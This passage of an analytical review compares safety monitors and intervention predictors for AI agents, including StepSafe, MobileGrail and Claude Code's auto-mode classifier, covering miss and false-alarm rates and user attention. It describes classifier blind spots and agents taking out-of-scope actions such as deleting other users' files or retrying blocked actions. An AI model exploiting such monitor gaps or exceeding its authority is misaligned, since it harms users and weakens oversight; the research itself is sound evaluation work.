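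The test is only as reliable as the model's judgment, because the same model writes the rules and decides what they excuse. A rule could also pass when tested against five known violations and still excuse a sixth. But the rules guide only the teacher during training, so a bad rule would not directly override the monitor once it is in use.

The rules seem to counteract a bias towards intervening. When the teacher received only the descriptions of violations, the share of safe runs left alone fell from 79.1% to 77.1%. When it also received the rules, the share rose to 80.0%.

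### Which stages improve the trade-off?

After each stage of training, Gu and colleagues tested the 4B model on five benchmarks with 4,033 runs in total. They counted an unsafe run as a miss if the monitor did not intervene at or before the last preventable step. They also made 327 pairs from two of the benchmarks, each matching an unsafe run with a safe run of the same task. A monitor that only recognises risky-sounding tasks would do badly on these pairs because it would treat both runs alike.

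| Stage of training | Unsafe runs missed | Safe runs left alone | Youden's J | Pairs: unsafe run flagged | Pairs: safe run left alone | Pairs: both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 64.1% | 0.29 | 91.4% | 43.4% | 36.4% |
| Supervised training | 35.4% | 81.8% | 0.46 | 86.2% | 83.4% | 70.9% |
| + stage-dependent rewards | 27.2% | 79.1% | 0.52 | 91.4% | 76.2% | 68.2% |
| + false-alarm feedback | 27.6% | 80.0% | 0.53 | 92.0% | 82.8% | 75.5% |

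(Youden's J uses the benchmarks' own labels and includes runs without timing labels, so it does not follow exactly from the first two columns.)

Supervised training accounts for almost three quarters of the total gain in Youden's J. The supervised model left far more safe runs alone than the untrained model did, and missed only slightly more unsafe ones.

Adding the rewards cut misses by 8.2 percentage points but increased the share of safe runs wrongly flagged by 2.7 points. Lowering the supervised model's threshold would have achieved part of this reduction in misses. If its scores for safe and unsafe runs followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold low enough to flag 2.7 points more of the safe runs would have cut misses by about 3.6 points. By this rough estimate, the rewards also improved the trade-off itself. The matched pairs show no such improvement, since the model trained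 with the rewards caught 5.2 points more of the unsafe runs but wrongly flagged 7.2 points more of the safe ones, which slightly lowered its Youden's J.

The false-alarm feedback has the opposite pattern. Across the five benchmarks, it raised Youden's J by only 0.011. That is too little to distinguish from chance, because the standard deviation was 0.008 when Gu and colleagues trained the full model with three random seeds. On the matched pairs, however, the feedback reduced the share of safe runs that the model flagged by 6.6 percentage points, and the model still caught as many unsafe runs. Gu and colleagues report a statistically significant increase in pairs where the model judged both runs correctly. The 327 pairs cover only 36 tasks, so they may be weaker evidence than 327 independent pairs would be.

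Compared with supervised training alone, the finished model misses far fewer unsafe runs but leaves 1.8 percentage points fewer of the safe runs alone, so it improves only one side of the trade-off. Gu and colleagues also trained a version with a reward of 1.25 instead of 1 for correctly continuing. It missed 32.4% of unsafe runs and left 84.3% of safe runs alone, both better than the supervised model. However, its advantage in catching unsafe runs depends on the measure. Recall on the benchmarks' own labels, which ignores timing, is nearly the same for the two models, at 64.0% and 64.4%.

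The reinforcement learning stage also used more data than the supervised stage, about 22,000 annotated steps compared with 2,402. More labels alone do not seem to explain the gain, because supervised training on all the annotated steps did no better than training on the smaller set. It gave a Youden's J of 0.25 to 0.45, depending on the format and the balance of the examples.

### Do other monitors show the same gain?

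*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained another 4B monitor, which classifies actions and runs as safe or unsafe, and compared several ways to correct its tendency to flag too much. One version of its reinforcement learning measures accuracy on safe and unsafe examples during training and gives more weight to whichever class has the lower accuracy. The last column is calculated from the other two.

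| Training | Safe examples classified correctly | Unsafe examples classified correctly | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 69.3% | 91.1% | 0.60 |
| 70% safe examples | 84.5% | 76.2% | 0.61 |
| GRPO | 75.3% | 88.3% | 0.64 |
| GRPO, fixed extra weight on safe examples | 85.4% | 77.5% | 0.63 |
| GRPO, weights that adapt during training | 78.4% | 86.4% | 0.65 |

Changing the mix of examples moved the monitor along the curve but left Youden's J almost unchanged. Ordinary GRPO raised J by about 0.03, and adaptive weights added about another 0.01. Although that second gain was small, adaptive weights raised the score for completing ordinary tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents, from 85.3 with ordinary GRPO to 90.7. The share of harmful attempts that succeeded also rose, from 0.9% to 1.2%.

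*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) reports better timing but no clear improvement in the trade-off. Its monitor runs on a phone and checks the actions of an agent using the phone's apps. Like StepSafe, the monitor may intervene before the rule-breaking step, but its reward doesn't favour any particular moment for doing so. Blocking the rule-breaking step scores +2 and allowing it −2. Earlier in the period when intervention is justified, both choices score 0. Everywhere else, allowing an action scores +1 and blocking it −1.

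| Model | Training | Blocked too early | Violations allowed | Safe runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 2B | Supervised | 11.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| Qwen, 2B | + GRPO | 5.2% | 20.3% | 15.7% |
| LFM, 1.6B | Supervised | 9.7% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| LFM, 1.6B | + GRPO | 3.8% | 30.0% | 16.2% |

Reinforcement learning halved the premature blocks for both models. The larger model missed slightly more violations and blocked slightly more safe runs. The smaller model's rate of missed violations rose by 7.2 points, while its rate of blocked safe runs fell by 8.1 points. The larger model did not learn to block fewer safe runs partly because, in 90% of its groups of answers on those runs, every answer was already "allow", so comparing the answers gave it nothing to learn from.

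Reinforcement learning may be unnecessary when there is plenty of good supervision. *SAFETY SENTRY* uses only supervised fine-tuning, on 7,767 examples. On its own test set, the model asked about 5.05% of the actions it should have run, and ran 4.96% of those it should have asked about. On an email service absent from its training data, these rates rose to 16.5% and 7.7%. The model's developers can also adjust the trade-off between the two errors by changing a threshold, whereas Gu and colleagues had to retrain StepSafe with a different reward.

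### Low miss rates and frontier models

Some monitors miss far fewer unsafe runs than StepSafe because they flag most of the safe ones too. Gu and colleagues ran all the monitors below on the same benchmarks:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs missed | Safe runs left alone | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% | 0.31 |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 41.3% | 0.35 |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% | 0.46 |
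| StepSafe, 4B | 27.6% | 80.0% | 0.53 |
| StepSafe, 8B | 21.7% | 74.8% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.0% | 74.9% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 19.0% | 76.6% | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% | 0.67 |

Whether AgentDoG's low miss rate is worth its false alarms depends on how common unsafe runs are. If half of all runs were unsafe, AgentDoG would be a better choice than StepSafe-4B if a miss were more than twice as bad as a false alarm. If only one run in 100 were unsafe, a miss would have to be about 200 times as bad. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AgentDoG and ShieldAgent, which were built to judge complete runs but here had to judge every step.

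Doubling StepSafe's size mainly traded missed unsafe runs for false alarms. The 8B version missed unsafe runs at a rate 5.9 percentage points lower than the 4B version, but flagged safe runs at a rate 5.2 points higher. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol missed fewer unsafe runs and flagged fewer safe ones than the 4B version, without any training on this data. A small monitor can still be the practical choice where privacy matters. Zhang and colleagues point out that a cloud monitor sends every screen to its provider, including payments and private messages.

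All these rates are per run, so they cannot be compared directly with the per-step rates for the CowCorpus predictors. They also depend on run length. StepSafe's training runs average about seven annotated steps. If the safe test runs are about as long and errors at different steps are independent, flagging 20% of them corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 3% per step. At that rate, the monitor would interrupt about 80% of 50-step safe runs.

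The scoring may also understate how often StepSafe would interrupt someone. The monitor gives a risk from 0 to 100 with each answer, and Gu and colleagues count an "ask" as an intervention only if the risk is at least 50. An "ask" with a lower risk doesn't count as a false alarm, although the user would still have to respond to it.

A second model checked GPT-5.6 Luna's labels, but no human annotators did. This affects the miss rates, which depend on where Luna placed the last preventable step, but not Youden's J or the share of safe runs left alone, which use the benchmarks' own labels. The two kinds of label agree well. For 12 of 14 monitors, the share of unsafe runs caught in time was within 2.3 points of the share caught according to the benchmarks. This suggests that Luna did not generally place the last preventable step too early. It is little evidence of how well Luna placed the first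 visible sign of risk. Gu and colleagues call that sign subjective, and it determines when StepSafe's reward starts to favour asking.

Zhang and colleagues had firmer evidence for the rule-breaking step. They built 32 phone apps that record what each action changes, such as whether a payment went through. They still needed a model to judge whether the user had authorised the change, but the app's records showed whether it had happened. Nobody can label recordings from ordinary commercial apps this way, because those apps don't expose their internal records.

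## What happens when a predictor decides when users are interrupted?

Guo and colleagues tested their CowCorpus predictors on recorded runs, so the flags didn't interrupt anyone. They then built the predictors into a working browser agent and asked people what they thought of it.

### A browser agent that asks less often

The new agent, PlowPilot, adds a predictor to the CowPilot extension. CowPilot announces every action and waits up to five seconds for the user to object, while PlowPilot prompts the user only when it predicts an intervention. Guo and colleagues invited the original 20 participants to try it, and four did. The paper's summary gives a 36.8% increase in how useful users found the agent, but the section on the study gives an average improvement of 26.5% across all the ratings. Guo and colleagues do not explain the difference.

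Participants used a seven-point scale to answer six questions about how much of the work they had to do themselves, whether the effort of stepping in was justified, whether being able to step in reduced the benefits of automation, and how they felt about control, preferences and speed. For example, the average rating for finishing tasks faster than by hand rose from 4.05 to 5.25, a 30% increase but only a fifth of the scale's range.

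The study can't show that the predictor caused the improvement, because it didn't randomly assign participants to the two systems. All four had already practised on the same ten shared tasks. They were also the only people from the original 20 to accept the invitation, so they may have liked this kind of tool more than the others did. With only four people, a one-point change in one answer moves that question's average by 0.25.

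Guo and colleagues write that they compared these ratings with the same four people's earlier ones, but this seems to be incorrect. Four whole-number ratings always average to a multiple of 0.25, so the earlier speed rating of 4.05 must come from more people. Twenty ratings adding up to 81 would give exactly that average. If the baseline is the average of all the original participants, and the four who came back had already liked CowPilot more than the rest did, part of the reported gain existed before the predictor was added.

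Users were most likely pleased with the predictor because it seldom interrupts them, even though it catches only about one intervention in five. On the recorded test steps, the fine-tuned LLaVA model, from which the deployed models were developed, flagged 17 of 251 steps. At that rate, about half of runs with seven agent steps would contain a question, whereas CowPilot pauses seven times in each such run. If PlowPilot skips those pauses, each run is also up to 35 seconds shorter, which could explain its better speed rating even if the predictor's timing made no difference.

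The same model would miss roughly 0.8 interventions per run. Users may not have minded, since many tasks were searches for information, where a mistake does little harm. They may also not have noticed, because people see fewer of an agent's mistakes when they aren't monitoring it, and Guo and colleagues attribute the higher satisfaction partly to users no longer having to monitor the agent continuously. The study reports only ratings, so it is unclear whether PlowPilot completed as many tasks correctly as CowPilot.

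Testing two more versions of the agent, one that asked equally often but at random steps and one that never asked, would have settled much of this. If users had liked those versions just as much, the predictor's choice of steps would have made no difference to how much they liked the agent.

### When a robot should call its operator

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) compared three conditions: no alerts, alerts from a fixed rule and alerts from a learned policy. Twenty people supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking the labels it had given to objects. When the robot got stuck, they could guide it by placing a waypoint on a map. Each person completed one ten-minute session per condition, in random order. The fixed rule raised an alert if the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres for more than 12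 seconds, or had mapped no new ground in 10 seconds.

The learned policy was trained by reinforcement learning on stored records of 134 simulated missions. Its network also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make with a person's help. Most alerts came when the network predicted little progress alone, and among those cases, it raised alerts more often when it predicted that help was likely to work. Its target is therefore whether stepping in would help, while PlowPilot's is whether the user would step in.

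| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts that led to an intervention and further progress | | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The improvement came mainly from removing needless alerts. Multiplying the averages suggests that the fixed rule raised about eight alerts per session that led to progress and nine that did not, compared with about seven and four for the learned policy. Fewer interruptions can't be the whole explanation, because the sessions without any alerts had the highest workload and the least exploration. Participants said the alerts helped most while they were busy with the object labels.

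Despite the difference between the two kinds of alerts, participants rated them almost equally useful, at 5.21 and 5.29, and their trust in the robot did not differ significantly. Ratings like those in the PlowPilot study may therefore be a poor guide to how well an alert system works.

The fixed rule was also a fairly weak baseline. In simulation, Jiang and colleagues compared the learned policy with LinUCB, a simpler learning method that picks the action with the best estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. With simulated expert operators, the robot explored 199 m² under the fixed rule, 224 m² under LinUCB and 232 m² under the learned policy. LinUCB therefore achieved about three quarters of the learned policy's gain over the fixed rule; with simulated novices, it achieved about 60%. The outdoor trial did not include LinUCB.

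Counting progress after an intervention as success can credit the operator with a recovery the robot might have made by itself. To check this, Jiang and colleagues restored 40 simulated situations and continued each one with and without help. Help added an average of 7.7 m² of exploration (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0), but the simulated operators responded immediately, which real ones often don't. Most of the 20 participants were novices, they worked in only one environment, and nobody measured how often the robot needed help without raising an alert. Ten minutes is also too short to find out whether operators gradually stop looking at the map.

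### A classifier in place of the approving user

Claude Code's auto mode has been in use for longer and by many more people. In this mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks any that look dangerous unless the user has authorised them. Anthropic launched it on March 24, 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*), and made it the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a later release that starts interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan.

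Reading files and editing files inside the project don't normally need the classifier's approval. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go through up to two stages:

1. A language model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions and answers with a single token, block or allow. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
2. If the answer is "block", the model reads the same input again and reasons step by step before making the final decision.

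The input leaves out the agent's own explanations, which might talk the classifier into approving something. It also leaves out the results of earlier commands. Anthropic measured how each stage affects the two kinds of error:

| | False alarms, 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses, 52 dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Youden's J is slightly lower with both stages (0.83) than with the first stage alone (0.85). The second stage is still worthwhile if dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the first stage alone would raise about 91 false alarms for every dangerous action it caught, while the two stages together would raise about five.

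The miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate. The 17% figure comes from 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, rather than sampling at random, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. It used the same cases to tune the first stage, which may make the results look better than they would on new cases.

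In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history.

### Why auto mode can tolerate false alarms

If an agent submits 200 actions to the classifier and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or 55%. Stopping the session each time would make long tasks impractical, so the block goes back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to continue. On average, 200 actions produce only 0.8 false alarms, and each usually delays the agent by one retry without taking the user's time.

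Auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval only after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, any allowed action resets the count of three, and approving the action in the prompt resumes auto mode. If false alarms were independent, it would take about 5,000 checked actions on average to produce 20, and three in a row would almost never happen. False alarms will therefore interrupt the user mainly when the agent keeps trying variations of an action the classifier blocks. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

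A retry is also less useful if the agent doesn't know what was wrong. In most sessions, the agent now receives only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier" instead of a written explanation. By contrast, HiSentinel, the small monitor for coding agents, writes a specific correction.

In auto mode, Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a company article about three customers. One of them, the software company Gusto, found that the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of its sessions. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier works. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions would have a 10% chance of a block even if the agent did nothing dangerous.

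Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes work, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier tasks.

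### When the request leaves out the limits

The classifier does much worse when the user's instructions don't make clear what the agent may touch. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up files or cancelling jobs on shared systems. Of the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it allowed 70.3% of those that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 31.9% of the others. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to the different workload.

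In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tasks with a newer version. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%). With so few actions, this is not clearly better than blocking at random. The classifier was also inconsistent, missing 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three rounds of checking.

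As in the toothpaste example, most of these errors occurred because the relevant rule was unstated. One user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but didn't say that it should delete only that user's own files. Across the three products that Yang and colleagues tested, 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so no classifier could have applied them.

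Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the permitted owner, environment and part of the software. When Claude Code's classifier reviewed the same actions again, its miss rate on actions that broke unstated rules fell from 67% to 8%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 42% to 2%. Using stronger models had not reliably reduced misses. Supplying the missing information greatly reduced both kinds of error, whereas changing a threshold reduces one kind only by increasing the other.

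The added sentence also helped the agents. When they repeated the whole tasks with it, none proposed an out-of-scope action, and the share of tasks Claude Code finished correctly rose from 25% to 94%. Asking a good question at the start of a task may therefore prevent more trouble than improving the check at every step. However, the added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key and were always complete. Real users would have to write such limits themselves or answer questions about them, and Yang and colleagues did not measure how many questions that would take.

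### Do users stop watching?

A user who trusts a predictor to interrupt at the right moments has less reason to watch the agent in between, and then nobody corrects the mistakes that the predictor misses. Let r be the predictor's recall, w the share of mistakes that a user catches by watching every step, and v the share of unflagged mistakes that the user still catches when relying on the prompts. If users respond correctly to every flag, the total share caught is

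r + (1 − r) × v

If users catch every mistake the predictor flags, it improves on watching alone only when v, the share of unflagged mistakes they still catch, is greater than (w − r)/(1 − r). Here w is the share of all mistakes they catch by watching alone, and r is the predictor's recall. Suppose that w is 60% and that r is 22%, the predictor's recall on CowCorpus. Users must then catch at least 49% of the unflagged mistakes. If they catch only 20% of them, they catch 38% of all mistakes, fewer than they would without the predictor.

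Users who catch 60% of problems themselves would be better protected if they stopped watching and relied on a predictor with 83% recall, which is Anthropic's estimate for auto mode. They would be less protected if they relied on one with 46% recall, as in Yang and colleagues' ambiguous tasks. Even that would be an improvement for inattentive users, since the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

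Some direct evidence suggests that users let the system decide when they need to be involved. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) studied a system that predicts when a person needs help and then offers it. Several participants described waiting for the system's help, and some were frustrated when it didn't come. Users of auto mode also report watching less. A software engineer at the robotics company Nuro told Vorwerck that he runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when he needs to. A manager at Garner Health said that employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours. Anthropic chose these customers for publicity, but they have no obvious reason to exaggerate how little they watch.

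The same people remain careful about some kinds of work, but this protects them only from dangers they expect. The Nuro engineer reviews each comment before the agent posts it on a colleague's code, and a Gusto engineer checks every action by hand when the agent works on production systems.

Mistakes can restore people's attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents, several participants checked tasks more carefully after a visible failure, though the effect appeared to be short-lived. One participant had believed that all three tasks had gone well before learning that one had failed. Users also have to find out about the failure, which is less likely if the predictor missed it and nobody was watching.

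In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users interrupt the agent more often than newcomers do, which complicates the claim that people simply stop watching. But an interruption rate doesn't measure what share of the agent's mistakes users catch, and the data predate auto mode.

Prompts may also affect what people look at. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised web agents on sites designed to manipulate customers. In most tasks, they avoided manipulation more often than agents working alone, but some looked only at the item the agent had selected and overlooked manipulative claims about other products. A prompt about one proposed click might narrow attention in the same way, though the study did not test that.

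*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people will become less able to oversee agents. It cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are well documented, but the long-term decline is a prediction. Measuring a predictor's effect on oversight would mean giving one to a random half of users and counting how many unflagged mistakes each half caught over the following weeks, which none of these studies did.

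### What happens to the training data

Once a predictor is in use, the records it produces differ from CowCorpus because the agent can pause before the user has a chance to act. Suppose the shopping agent proposes to open the $140 shoes, pauses, and asks whether to continue, and the user says no. Without the pause, she might have stopped the agent anyway, or she might have overlooked the price. The record doesn't show which she would have done.

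If an agent pauses to show its proposed action and the user approves, her approval is also weak evidence that she would have stayed silent without the prompt, because seeing the proposal may have influenced her. In a similar setup in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people received the questions on which a model had low confidence, sometimes with the model's suggestions. When the model was wrong, 61% of the people who saw its suggestions still adopted them.

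An invented example illustrates how this could distort the next predictor. In 1,000 steps, attentive users would step in at 100. A deployed predictor flags 60 steps, including 30 of those 100. That leaves 70 unflagged steps where users should step in, but they now watch less and do so at only 35. The developer can use these records in several ways:

- Counting every pause as an intervention gives 95 interventions, which is close to the true number. But 30 of them are the old predictor's false alarms, and the new predictor will learn to repeat them.
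- Leaving out the steps with a pause gives 35 interventions in 940 steps, or 3.7%, although the true rate was 10%. The new predictor will ask less often and will have no examples of the interventions that the old one recognised.
- Counting only the pauses at which the user changed the agent's action is better, but the prompt itself influences that answer. It also does nothing about the 35 interventions that no longer happen.

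These distortions follow from how the records are produced, but neither the PlowPilot study nor Anthropic's reports on auto mode measure their size in practice.

In auto mode, users can also report false alarms more easily than misses. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions and lets users retry one with manual approval. A retry is good evidence that the block was unnecessary. When the classifier allows a dangerous action, developers get no similar evidence unless someone notices the damage. Some of the 52 dangerous actions in Anthropic's test came from employees who had refused a prompt, but auto mode removes most of those prompts, so it produces fewer refusals to learn from. If developers rely on the feedback they receive, they will tend to make the classifier more permissive.

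A partial remedy is to suppress a small random share of the flags on steps that the user can easily undo, and record whether the user steps in without being asked. If the system suppresses 5% of such flags, each suppressed flag represents 20 flags. At the rate the fine-tuned LLaVA model flags steps, this would yield one case in about 300 steps, even if every flagged step were easy to undo. Collecting 100 cases would take over 4,000 seven-step runs, more than ten times as many as CowCorpus contains. Asking the user at a few random unflagged steps would similarly help to estimate how much the predictor misses.

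Suppressing flags shows what users do now, though, and users who have stopped watching will also stay silent at the steps where flags are suppressed. To learn whether help would have been useful, a developer could restore the situation and continue it with and without help, as Jiang and colleagues did with their simulated robot. That comparison doesn't depend on whether anyone was paying attention, but it requires a realistic simulation of both the environment and the person.
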